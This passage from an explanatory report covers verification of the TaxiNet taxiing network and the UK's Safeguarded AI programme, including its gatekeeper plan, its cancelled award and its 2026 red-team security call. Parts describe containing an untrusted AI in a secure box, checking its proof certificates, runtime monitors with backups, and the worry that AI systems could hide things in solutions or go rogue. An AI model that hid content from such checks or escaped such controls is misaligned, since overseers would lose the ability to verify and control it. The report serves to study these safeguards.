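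Retraining removed the dependence on time of day, but the crossing was harder to fix. The last network rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed by several meters, and it did worse than the two other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the score of the network that had reached 82% fell to 73% after further training with extra images of the crossing. A programmer who repairs one line of ordinary code can usually tell which other parts depend on it, but retraining changes the whole network, so every repair requires a new round of tests.

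Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and add that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. The percentages depend on the conditions they chose. The failure rate would be different at an airport where it seldom rains, or where aircraft start on the centerline. Even 4,000 random runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one run in 1,300 fails.

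### A proof over generated images

Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every starting position, so they needed a mathematical description of the images. For this, they trained a second neural network, called a generator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers that can vary freely, and produces an image of the runway as seen from that position and heading. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view.

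The researchers then connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network takes four numbers and produces a steering angle, with the image as an intermediate step. Verifying a network with four inputs is feasible, and the specification no longer has to be written in terms of pixels.

The rest of the proof works like the one for the cart, with 16,384 cells of position and heading in place of the boxes. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the network could produce, whatever the values of the two extra numbers. The researchers used this range to follow the aircraft from cell to cell. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, will be near the center within 16 seconds and stay there. When the aircraft starts near the edge and points outward, the method could not rule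 out that it would leave the runway, probably because it has no time to turn.

Cai, Fan and Bak verified the same system again in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), and they list the simplifications that made the original proof possible. The camera's color images have 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, but Katz and colleagues verified a smaller version of TaxiNet that takes gray images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Their first generator was too complicated for the verification tool, so they trained a simpler one to imitate it.

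The guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the researchers moved the difficulty from the specification to the world model. They checked the model by measuring the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the closest image the generator could produce. This check is sensible, but it can only find gaps among images someone has already collected. All of the training images came from X-Plane and showed a single 200-meter stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover the afternoon shadows that caused the larger TaxiNet to fail.

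The researchers also narrowed the model after seeing their first results. The generator drew flawed pictures when its two extra numbers were near the ends of their range of −1 to 1, so the researchers reduced the range to −0.8 to 0.8. They checked that this hardly affected the match with the training images, and a proof need not cover pictures no camera would take. But deciding which images count as real required human judgment, which a proof checker cannot replace.

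### From error rates to leaving the taxiway

The next method needs no model of the camera. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used the full-size TaxiNet and 11,108 labeled images from Boeing. They divided the taxiway into five strips, from far left to far right, and the heading into left, straight and right. They counted how often the network gave each answer for each true position. The network identified the correct strip for 62% of the images and the correct heading for 70%.

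These counts replace both the camera and the network in the model. At each step, the model draws a random estimate of the aircraft's true position and heading, using the measured frequencies, and the controller acts on that estimate. A probabilistic model checker adds up the probability of every sequence of steps that ends with the aircraft more than 8 meters from the centerline, which counts as leaving the taxiway. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second.

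The published frequencies are enough to work out a short example by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead, can leave the taxiway on the right in three steps if the controller turns right once and then fails twice to turn back.

| Step | Where the aircraft is | Wrong action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the centerline, pointing straight | Turns right | 26.6% |
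| 2 | Right of center, pointing right | Goes straight, should turn left | 19.9% |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Goes straight, should turn left | 17.2% |

The first figure comes from two kinds of mistake. The controller turns right if the network classifies the aircraft as on the centerline but pointing left, which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304, or 25.6%. The controller also turns right if the network classifies the aircraft as left of center and not pointing right, which adds 0.010 × 0.979, or 1.0%. The same method gives the other two rows.

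If the mistakes are independent, the probability of all three is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. This is far lower than the error rate for a single image, because one correct estimate is usually enough to bring the aircraft back. Leaving on the left in three steps is about 160 times less likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network does better when the aircraft is heading left, and suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

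But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Images taken moments apart are nearly identical, and a shadow that misleads the network in one will probably be there in the next. Suppose that, because of the light, the network makes these mistakes twice as often in half of all taxi runs and never in the other half. The average error rates stay the same, so a test on a mixed collection of images would give the same table. In the bad half, each of the three probabilities doubles, so their product is eight times larger. Averaged over all runs, the probability of leaving on the right is four times larger, or 3.6%.

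In the worst case, the conditions that cause the rarest mistake always cause the other two as well. The probability of all three occurring together is then 17.2%, the same as that of the rarest mistake and 19 times what it would be if the mistakes were independent. If the mistakes never occurred in the same run, the probability would be zero. Error rates measured one image at a time are therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 17.2%.

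Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the test images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions do not change over time. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but within a two-hour limit they could do so only for about as many steps as in the example. The intervals would not correct for images taken in conditions unlike those the aircraft will meet.

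Evidence of such a dependence came later, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which tabulates TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centerline and pointing straight ahead, the published excerpts show 964 correct estimates and 92 wrong ones in bright conditions, and 499 correct and 648 wrong in dark conditions. Nearly all the errors in dark conditions are the same mistaken heading.

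In the earlier study, Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a filter. They found patterns of activity inside the network that tended to accompany large errors, and had the system reject any image that produced such a pattern. About 82% of the images passed. With the error rates for those images, the probability of leaving on the right in three steps falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it goes into a safe state. If the images are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million, so the aircraft would almost never stop. But if glare lasts long enough to spoil ten images in a row, the aircraft could stop quite often.

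The proof over generated images does not need the errors to be independent, as the probabilistic model does. Katz and colleagues allowed for the worst image the generator could produce at every step, so their guarantee holds however the images are related. Their proof needs no error rates, but it does assume that the generator depicts the runway faithfully. The probabilistic model avoids that assumption because it doesn't use images of the runway.

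### A monitor that can stop the aircraft

Darren Cofer, who had helped to secure the HACMS aircraft, led a team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the rule in civil aviation that software must meet its requirements and do nothing else. Engineers normally check the second part by tracing every piece of code to a requirement and confirming that their tests have exercised it. A neural network's code can't be traced to requirements in this way, so the network may always have unintended behavior. Cofer proposed to let TaxiNet steer but to prevent such behavior from endangering the aircraft, instead of trying to show that the network was accurate.

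Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looks for the centerline in the camera image with conventional edge detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It is for moments when both of the others are unavailable.

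A small program called the monitor selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Another, the contingency manager, compares this estimate with the limits of the safe area and issues one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in charge. SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed, which gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and shortens the stopping distance. Halving the speed cuts that distance to a quarter if the aircraft brakes equally hard. HALT stops the aircraft. The contingency manager can also slow or stop the aircraft before it reaches the edge of the safe area, based on where it is predicted to come to rest. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when it can return to normal.

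The team wrote formal specifications for the selector and the contingency manager, then used a tool to generate both programs from the specifications, with proofs that the programs meet them. It used AGREE, the tool from HACMS, to check that the contracts of all the components are compatible. The proofs cover the decisions but not the measurements, so a wrong estimate can still lead to a wrong command.

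To test the design, the team deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning images, and then had it steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon. The aircraft strayed without the monitors, but the system intervened in time when they were running. A network trained only on afternoon images produced a similar result at noon. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no failure rates.

A GPS monitor may be accurate enough to keep an aircraft from going 8 meters off the centerline without being accurate enough to replace the network that steers it. If its measurement of sideways velocity is wrong by 5 centimeters per second, its position will be wrong by 3 meters after a minute, which is twice the 1.5 meters that Boeing allowed for tracking the centerline. The inertial monitor drifts much faster. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity,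 adds up to 18 meters in the same time, so it can bridge only a short gap.

The vision monitor is a less independent check than the others because it uses the same camera as the network. Where another runway hides the markings, both could fail together, so multiplying their error rates would again underestimate the chance of a joint failure. GPS and inertial sensors do not depend on the markings. Of the four methods, this method relies least on knowing what the runway will look like, and it is the only one that could keep the aircraft safe when the runway looks like nothing anyone had anticipated.

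This approach needs a safe fallback that is simpler than the network, which Cofer lists as a possible problem. An aircraft on a taxiway can nearly always stop, although stopping unnecessarily on an active runway is itself dangerous. In the program's second phase, the team moved on to avoiding collisions in flight, where an aircraft cannot stop. The fallback became a conventional avoidance program, which is much harder to specify than a command to brake.

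### What ran on a real aircraft

Most of this work was done entirely on computers. Fremont and colleagues ran every test in the X-Plane flight simulator, and Katz and colleagues took all their images from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed a fixed collection of images and left tests on simulated hardware for later.

Boeing put some of the program's tools on a small test aircraft at the end of the first phase, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The aircraft taxied but did not fly. In one exercise, the tools detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. In another, the camera's picture became noisy or blocked, and the aircraft stopped until it could safely go on. DARPA describes these as successes but does not give the number of attempts. Neema said that important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world.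 The exercises are evidence that the fallback can work outside a simulator, but we can learn little from them about TaxiNet's accuracy, because the monitor can stop the aircraft when it should whether the network is good or bad.

The program's goal mentioned adversarial environments, but none of the four methods includes an attacker. The closest thing to an attack that they consider is a blocked camera. HACMS gave its red team six weeks at a time to look for attacks, and the published work on TaxiNet describes no similar exercise.

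### Later work on the same system

Researchers have since concentrated on the assumptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) reverses the usual order by starting with the safety of the whole aircraft and deriving the conditions that TaxiNet's estimates have to meet. Engineers then know what to look for in the network.

The 2025 study with separate tables for bright and dark conditions addresses part of the problem of correlated errors. It treats a trip as a series of stretches, each in its own conditions, and looks for a limit ε on the risk of failure in each stretch. If the aircraft starts a stretch in a state where the risk is at most ε in any of the conditions, it must also finish in such a state. A trip of *n* stretches then succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, whatever the order of the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues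 use the same formula for an imperfect world model. The calculation still requires error measurements for every condition that occurs, and it still treats the images within a stretch as independent.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe a better kind of generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They object that the older generator's two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof over them covers. Their model's extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. On the taxiing images, a version with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen pictures more accurately than the original generator with 2.8 million. They tested their new proof method on a simulated car that brakes for obstacles, but did not repeat the proof for taxiing. They acknowledge that "no formal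 guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

Boeing has since tested automatic taxiing on a full-size aircraft. In 2025 a Cessna Caravan taxied at a NASA site in California with its pilots largely off the controls (Boeing, 2025). The company does not mention TaxiNet, but Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes the system as based on machine learning and the tests as part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of such systems. In the design that Boeing and the agency are assessing, a learned component detects objects and markings, and a separate control system steers and brakes under a pilot's oversight.

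## Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2025: the first plan and what was cancelled

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59m over four years. David Dalrymple led it as programme director, ARIA's term for a program manager. Under the plan, an AI system would have to deliver a controller together with a proof that the controller was safe, and nobody would use the controller without the proof. The TaxiNet researchers had instead started with a neural network and looked for something they could prove about it. By the end of 2025 ARIA had cancelled the programme's largest award.

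### The gatekeeper workflow

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposed a gatekeeper, which lets another AI act only when its outputs come with a checked safety proof.

For an electricity grid, engineers would first write a world model and a safety specification, with help from AI assistants. The model would describe power stations, lines and demand. It should also connect to models of other things, such as epidemics, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. The specification would limit the probability of harm. In Dalrymple's example, an injury counts only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. People have to audit both the model and the specification, because every later step relies on them.

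A much more capable AI system then receives the model and the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for machine-learning teams, describes this system as unsafe to deploy directly, so it works inside a secure box. The AI produces a controller, such as a small neural network, and a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. If the program rejects the certificate, it returns an error message or an example of a failure, and the AI tries again.

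While the controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If the safety check on the main controller fails, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well, but its guarantee holds in more situations. Collins Aerospace had used a similar arrangement in its taxiing aircraft.

A small example shows why a certificate can be easy to check. Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid's frequency three steps from its target. Each second, the controller brings the frequency one step closer with probability 2/3, and otherwise it drifts one step further away. The grid recovers at zero steps and blacks out at ten. The AI's certificate gives every state a score, which is 1 at a blackout and halves with each step toward the target, so the starting score is 1/128. From any score *s*, the next score is 2*s* with probability 1/3 or *s*/2 with probability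 2/3, and the average is

(1/3 × 2*s*) + (2/3 × *s*/2) = *s*

The average score therefore never rises above 1/128. Since a blackout scores 1 and no state scores less than zero, the probability of a blackout is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. The checker only has to verify this one line of arithmetic. For a real grid, the AI would have to find a suitable score for a vast number of states and prove how the neural controller behaves in each one.

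If the controller actually succeeds only 60% of the time, the risk of a blackout is about 4.2%, five times the figure in the certificate. The checker would still accept the certificate, because it uses the world model's figure of 2/3.

Nathan Labenz put this worry to Dalrymple in 2026 in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that a world model seems only to move his uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple replied that good scientific theories are short, that people already know the right physics at the scale of their infrastructure, and that many thousands of scientists could audit the result. This answer is good for the laws that govern a power line but weaker for numbers like the 2/3, which depend on the state of particular equipment, as the braking of the HACMS ground vehicle did.

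The plan had also become less strict before most of the money was available. A revision of the thesis allowed methods whose estimates become correct only with unlimited computation. Such methods rank one level below a strong guarantee on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed.

### Three areas and their budgets

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each a sceptical claim to disprove.

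| Area | Claim to disprove | Planned demonstration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools that let experts without mathematical training write models and specifications, plus a proof checker | £21.1m |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones | £19m |
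| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organization that runs one in production | £13.8m |

ARIA offered the scaffolding money in three calls. The first offered £3.5m for mathematical theory. ARIA (2025) then offered £14.2m for software and user interfaces, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. For the third, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants, lists £3.4m for social scientists to study questions such as who should decide which risks are acceptable. For applications, another of its notices lists £5.4m for a first phase and £8.4m for a second. ARIA later renumbered the areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in its 2025 documents and applications in those from May 2026.

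The proposed applications included energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications and supply chains. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even a small improvement would be worth a lot. In telecommunications, a controller might assign radio channels so that transmitters use less energy. By April 2025 nine teams were working on the applications, two of them led from Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced the awards. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed people who run pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA planned to choose two to four areas in July 2026 and to have products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

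The machine-learning organization was to connect the other two areas by approving the software requirements, taking over the finished code and supplying the AI that the application teams would use. The planned timetable left those teams only about four months with the finished tools. The mathematicians were due to hand over the full modeling language in September 2026, and the programmers were due to finish implementing it in August or September 2027.

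### The £18m award

ARIA reserved £18m of its £19m machine learning budget for a single organization. Its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened in June and required the organization to be a UK non-profit with strong security and an independent-minded board. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. ARIA set these conditions because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. Applicants had up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organization, and they needed at least £3.6m in pledges from other funders. ARIA had set aside the remaining £1m to pay up to five teams for three and a half months of work on their proposals.

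In the call, ARIA also asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did the work, and to predict how the results would change over two years, including the effect of general progress in AI. ARIA therefore knew from the start that ordinary models might catch up. In April it had warned that it might fund nobody.

Applications were due on October 1, 2025, and ARIA published its explanation for stopping the award on November 28. It probably made the decision around the October deadline, because Dalrymple recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing". He could have meant just before the deadline or just after it.

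By Dalrymple's account, the decision took a few conversations. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select no one. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and they called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who answered, "Great, let's do it."

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects would run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. Kathleen Fisher, who had managed HACMS, was by then ARIA's chief executive, and the programme turned to verified security software. The two cancelled calls were worth £26.4m, or 45% of the programme's budget. ARIA moved the £18m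 to the scaffolding area, now called tooling, so the programme did not shrink.

### Faster progress and fading hopes of agreement

ARIA's first explanation was that AI had improved faster than it expected. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had predicted, and that the evaluator METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop would arrive "soon by default". Vilkinsons, the head of HASH, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme had originally considered fine-tuning frontier models a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools, but no longer did.

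This forecast was right about writing proofs, as the work on the 123 libraries and on Signal showed within a year. But the award had four objectives: to help experts write world models, to reason efficiently about those models, to verify that a plan is safe, and to train controllers that can pass verification. Better general models help with all four, most obviously with the proofs. But their improvement isn't evidence that a certified controller can run a grid better than an uncertified one, which the machine-learning area was set up to test.

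In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives the other reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

Agreement mattered because the programme, under its first thesis, was meant to change what governments and companies thought was in their interest. Dalrymple modeled their choice as a game in which each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. If that path takes 30 years and yields 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI, as he thought people then believed, nobody wants to cooperate. He argued that if it took under 15 years and yielded over 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value along the way, cooperating would be a rational choice for each player if the others did too. A successful programme was supposed to persuade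 them that these conditions held.

When Dalrymple explained the cancelled award in November 2025, he did not mention international agreement. When he discussed the prospect of an agreement in 2026, he cited a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a project to end China's dependence on foreign chip-making machines. That report probably came too late to influence a decision made around October 1. The loss of hope for an agreement therefore explains the programme's new direction better than it explains the cancelled award.

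For the applications, ARIA gave a related reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, assuming that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. Once they did, a safer alternative would do less to reduce the danger, because anyone could use the high-risk models. The argument is sound for catastrophic risk, but a grid operator would still want a reliable controller.

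### Discretion or retreat?

ARIA gives its programme directors the same sort of freedom that DARPA gives its managers, and Dalrymple used it well in one respect, by stopping before he spent the £18m. Elliott at DARPA had dropped his software only after language models overtook it. If Dalrymple had continued, applicants and reviewers would have worked for several more weeks on a competition that he expected nobody to win.

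However, he acted on a forecast, and the applications were supposed to contain evidence about it. Each would have reported what existing tools could do on all four objectives and how much they were likely to improve without the award. ARIA could have used those figures to identify which objectives general models would achieve, and funded the rest. A smaller award for training verifiable controllers might have been enough.

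Dropping the second phase of applications seems the greater loss. The nine teams had been preparing models, data and benchmarks to test whether a learned controller with a proof could do a valuable job better than existing methods. The defense programs never ran such a test. Nobody had compared the verified version of TaxiNet with a conventional system, for example. HACMS had already shown that verified software can resist attack, as Dalrymple said when he suggested a verified firewall as the programme's new demonstration. AI might make such software much cheaper, which would be valuable, but that would not test the sceptics' claim about learned controllers.

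ARIA has postponed this test but not abandoned it. Ammann's thesis still describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, and still lists energy and transport as places to use them once the tools mature. But the programme ends in December 2027, and the thesis leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year, so someone else may have to run the test.

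### Dalrymple's position in 2026

In the podcast interview, Dalrymple says the gatekeeper plan is still technically feasible but no longer politically feasible. In 2022 he estimated that it would take five to ten years, and he now thinks it would have needed to be ready already. He doubts governments and companies will slow down, because most of them do not believe the risk is high enough and some would rather race. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse.

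Dalrymple also specifies that, to be safe, the boxed AI would solve only problems with a single right answer, so that it had no freedom to hide anything in its solution. To design a protective mask, engineers would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until the AI could prove that only one design was best. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP. His 2024 threshold for cooperation was 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. The two percentages measure different things, but even complete success might have offered only a little more than the minimum he thought necessary.

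His current plan assumes that some AI systems will go rogue and that many others will be aligned, meaning they reliably act on good values. The aligned systems would form a coalition against the rogue ones and use the programme's tools to prove things to one another. He expects useful tools for world modeling by the end of 2027. When he gave the interview, the world-modeling work was still almost entirely theory.

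Dalrymple now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 5%, largely because his conversations with recent models have convinced him they are becoming wise. He admits he cannot transfer this evidence to anyone else. The gatekeeper was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI that wrote the proofs. In the coalition plan, proofs still let one AI check another's work, but the plan fails if too few capable systems are aligned. Ammann is more cautious, and her thesis lists whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" among the programme's open questions.

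## Safeguarded AI in 2026: verified security software tested by a red team

In 2026 Safeguarded AI became much more like HACMS. Nora Ammann, the new programme director, set out to fund several teams that would build and verify security software and a separate team that would attack it every eight weeks. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, now runs ARIA. Ilan Gur was still chief executive when ARIA stopped the £18m award in autumn 2025, and Fisher had the job by the time Ammann took over from Dalrymple.

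The programme probably began turning to security before Fisher arrived. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple already described plans to extend its tools from physical control systems to software and hardware verification, with HACMS as his precedent.

Ammann describes the HACMS precedent more favorably than the red team did. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in SoTA Letters inviting applications, she writes that HACMS produced verified flight-control software "that expert red teams could not break". But the helicopter's flight computer ran on an unverified operating system, and Draper's red team still found critical communications flaws in the final vehicles.

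### The thesis of May 2026

The revised thesis starts from the observation that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. Ammann wants to extend formal verification in scope, so that people can model more kinds of system, and in scale, so that verified systems get closer to real use. The earlier gatekeeper plan required a proof before a powerful AI could act. Under the revised plan, AI agents would produce proofs in bulk to make the software that society depends on harder to attack.

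Most of the money goes to tools. One group is working on a common mathematical language for world models and specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, which are scores whose average never rises, like the one in the power-grid example. Other teams are to build a database, for use by AI agents, that can reject changes submitted without a proof, and interfaces that help people audit specifications. Ammann expects this auditing to matter more as AI takes over the proofs, because people will then have to trust only the specification and its assumptions. Social scientists will study who should set acceptable levels of risk.

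Security comes first among the applications because AI is making attacks easier. In the call for proposals, Ammann cites a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview discovered in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

Ammann also argues that defenders can win in what she calls pure cyber, attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. The software's possible behaviors are limited, so if a specification describes the acceptable ones and a proof shows that the software stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". This is close to DARPA's claim that a proof means nobody can hack the system. Unlike DARPA, Ammann adds that specifications may be incomplete and threat models may omit real attacks, which is why she wants a red team.

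Her definition excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of attacks, by the call's estimate, so most of that cost would remain even with perfect software.

Ammann's letter tells the security teams to use whatever AI and tooling they can get, so they do not have to wait for ARIA's new tools. This avoids a weakness of the first plan, which left the application teams little time with the finished tools. It also means that a success in security would provide little evidence about the toolkit, on which ARIA is spending more.

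### Blue teams, a red team and eight-week cycles

The call opened on May 20, 2026 with £20m in funding. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams at £2.5m to £3.5m each and one red team at £2m to £3m. An organization could apply for both roles but not hold both. The red team works under a service contract that ties payments to the cycles, while the blue teams receive research funding.

Each cycle has six weeks of building and verification, one week of attack and one week of review. The red team can see the blue teams' work throughout the building period, so it can prepare. It then attacks and reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful break. In the last week, each blue team studies the report and agrees with ARIA on its next target.

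Work was due to start on September 1, 2026 and end in November 2027. Those 65 weeks allow about seven cycles, after time for ARIA's workshops and reporting periods. A blue team would typically have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or £1.4m over seven cycles, which is 40–56% of an award. Ammann puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, compared with 11 person-years for the proof alone. At Ammann's rate, a team of this size would verify only about 80 to 160 lines in six weeks, so it is unlikely to verify a substantial component unless the computing makes it much faster.

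### What a team has to declare

Applicants must name the component, the attacker they assume and the exact properties they will prove. They must list the trusted computing base and any remaining assumptions. They must also say which form of the program the proof covers, such as source code or machine code. ARIA says it will reject projects whose claims are "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped".

Teams keep ownership of the software they write but must publish every specification and proof. ARIA's reason is that trust in a verified system depends on outsiders being able to inspect the claim and the evidence. Anyone with a proof checker can then repeat the check, and anyone who understands the subject can ask whether the specification is strong enough. If the software stays private, a customer also needs to know that the proof is about the program they bought, which the thesis lists as an open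 problem.

ARIA's criteria for judging projects include the component's importance, the specification's quality, the threat model's realism, the proof's strength, performance under attack, AI's contribution, and the prospects for adoption. It sets no numerical thresholds, so a project could survive a poor performance in the attack week if ARIA thought it had learned enough.

### An SSH server, from specification to attack

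One of the six example targets in the call is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The client and server first agree on encryption keys. The client then proves who the user is, and the server opens a session only after that. Ammann's example covers the code that reads incoming messages and the code that manages these stages. The assumed attacker can be anywhere on the network, has no login, and can send the server any data.

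The draft specification has four parts:

- The server either processes an input as the SSH standard requires or rejects it.
- No malformed input causes a memory error.
- The server moves between stages only in ways the standard permits.
- It opens a session only after a valid login by an authorized user.

The last part can be proved by induction, much like the rule about positions in the binary search. The claim is that whenever a session is open for a user, the server has already accepted a valid login for that user on the same connection. This is true at the start because no session is open. The blue team then has to show that no message, at any stage, can make it false.

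Suppose a client sends the message "login succeeded", which only a server should send. A carelessly written server might record the login as complete and let the client in. The library libssh had a bug of this kind until 2018. The proof would fail at the step for that message, because a session could then open without a login. The team would have to fix the code to complete the proof.

Interruptions make the proof harder. SSH servers usually limit how long a client has to log in, and when that time runs out, the operating system can interrupt the server at any point. In regreSSHion, a 2024 flaw that Ammann cites, the code that handled this interruption used memory functions that were unsafe at that moment, and an attacker with good timing could take over the machine. The specification therefore has to hold wherever an interruption occurs, and testers would struggle to try every possible moment.

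If the proof is sound, the red team would waste its week sending random data to the server and would do better to look for things the specification leaves out. A server that rejects every message satisfies all four parts of the specification, so the red team could try to keep genuine users out, for example by occupying every available connection. It could also measure whether the server takes longer to refuse a real user name than an invented one, because the draft doesn't limit what response times reveal.

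The standard itself may be flawed. The Terrapin attack of 2023 let someone positioned between client and server delete messages unnoticed when the two used certain encryption modes, even if both followed the standard. A server proved to follow the standard could have the same weakness. This would not count as a failure in Ammann's example, because the attacker there only sends data to the server and does not intercept anyone else's.

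The example also assumes that the cryptographic code and the operating system's kernel are correct. A red team that broke in through the kernel would not have refuted the proof, but it would still have compromised the server. ARIA's red team should report such findings even if they contradict no theorem. The call allows for this, since the red team's task is to test the "full assurance case", including the assumptions.

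### Comparison with HACMS

| | HACMS | Safeguarded AI's security call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| Time for a main assessment | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Red team's access beforehand | Design meetings and source code | View of all work during the six weeks of building |
| What the red team attacks | Whole vehicles | Software components |
| Targets | The same vehicles throughout | Open to change every cycle |
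| Source of the proofs | Specialists with automated tools | Mainly AI, with a proof checker |
| Attack on the original system | Six weeks at the start | Not required |

Short cycles make sense when AI is improving quickly. HACMS could choose its vehicles in 2012 and expect much the same tools to be in use 18 months later. A team that fixed its targets in September 2026 for the following 15 months would probably find some of them too easy by the end. ARIA had already cancelled one award because general-purpose models were catching up with the work it funded. Eight-week targets reduce the risk of that happening again.

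If a blue team changes the target each cycle, however, nobody may ever attack the repaired versions. The HACMS red team returned to the same vehicles in every phase, and the blue teams removed many of the flaws it found along the way. ARIA's schedule has a week for reading the red team's report and choosing what to do next, but no separate time to repair the component and attack it again. The red team would therefore get only one week with each component, instead of the seven it would get if the blue team built on the same component for all seven cycles.

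Repairs that pass automatic checks are often wrong, as experts found with patches for the flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge. A machine-checked proof protects much better against a bad repair to the code, but not against a bad repair to the specification. ARIA could introduce no new targets in the last cycle and have the red team attack the repaired versions of all earlier targets.

Using AI to write proofs changes the red team's job less than one might expect, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. The rare exceptions come from flaws in the checker, like those in Lean, and the call includes a verified proof checker among its examples for that reason. The risk is greater if AI also drafts the specification. A specialist who spends months on a proof by hand has many chances to notice that the theorem is not quite the one people need, but when an AI finishes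 the proof overnight, someone has to look for that mistake deliberately.

### What one week can reveal

Suppose a system has a flaw that takes a red team six weeks to find on average, with the same chance of finding it on any day. The team would find it within one week 15% of the time and within six weeks 63% of the time. If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system had such a flaw, a week of attacks that finds nothing should lower their estimate only to 46%, and six weeks should lower it to 27%.

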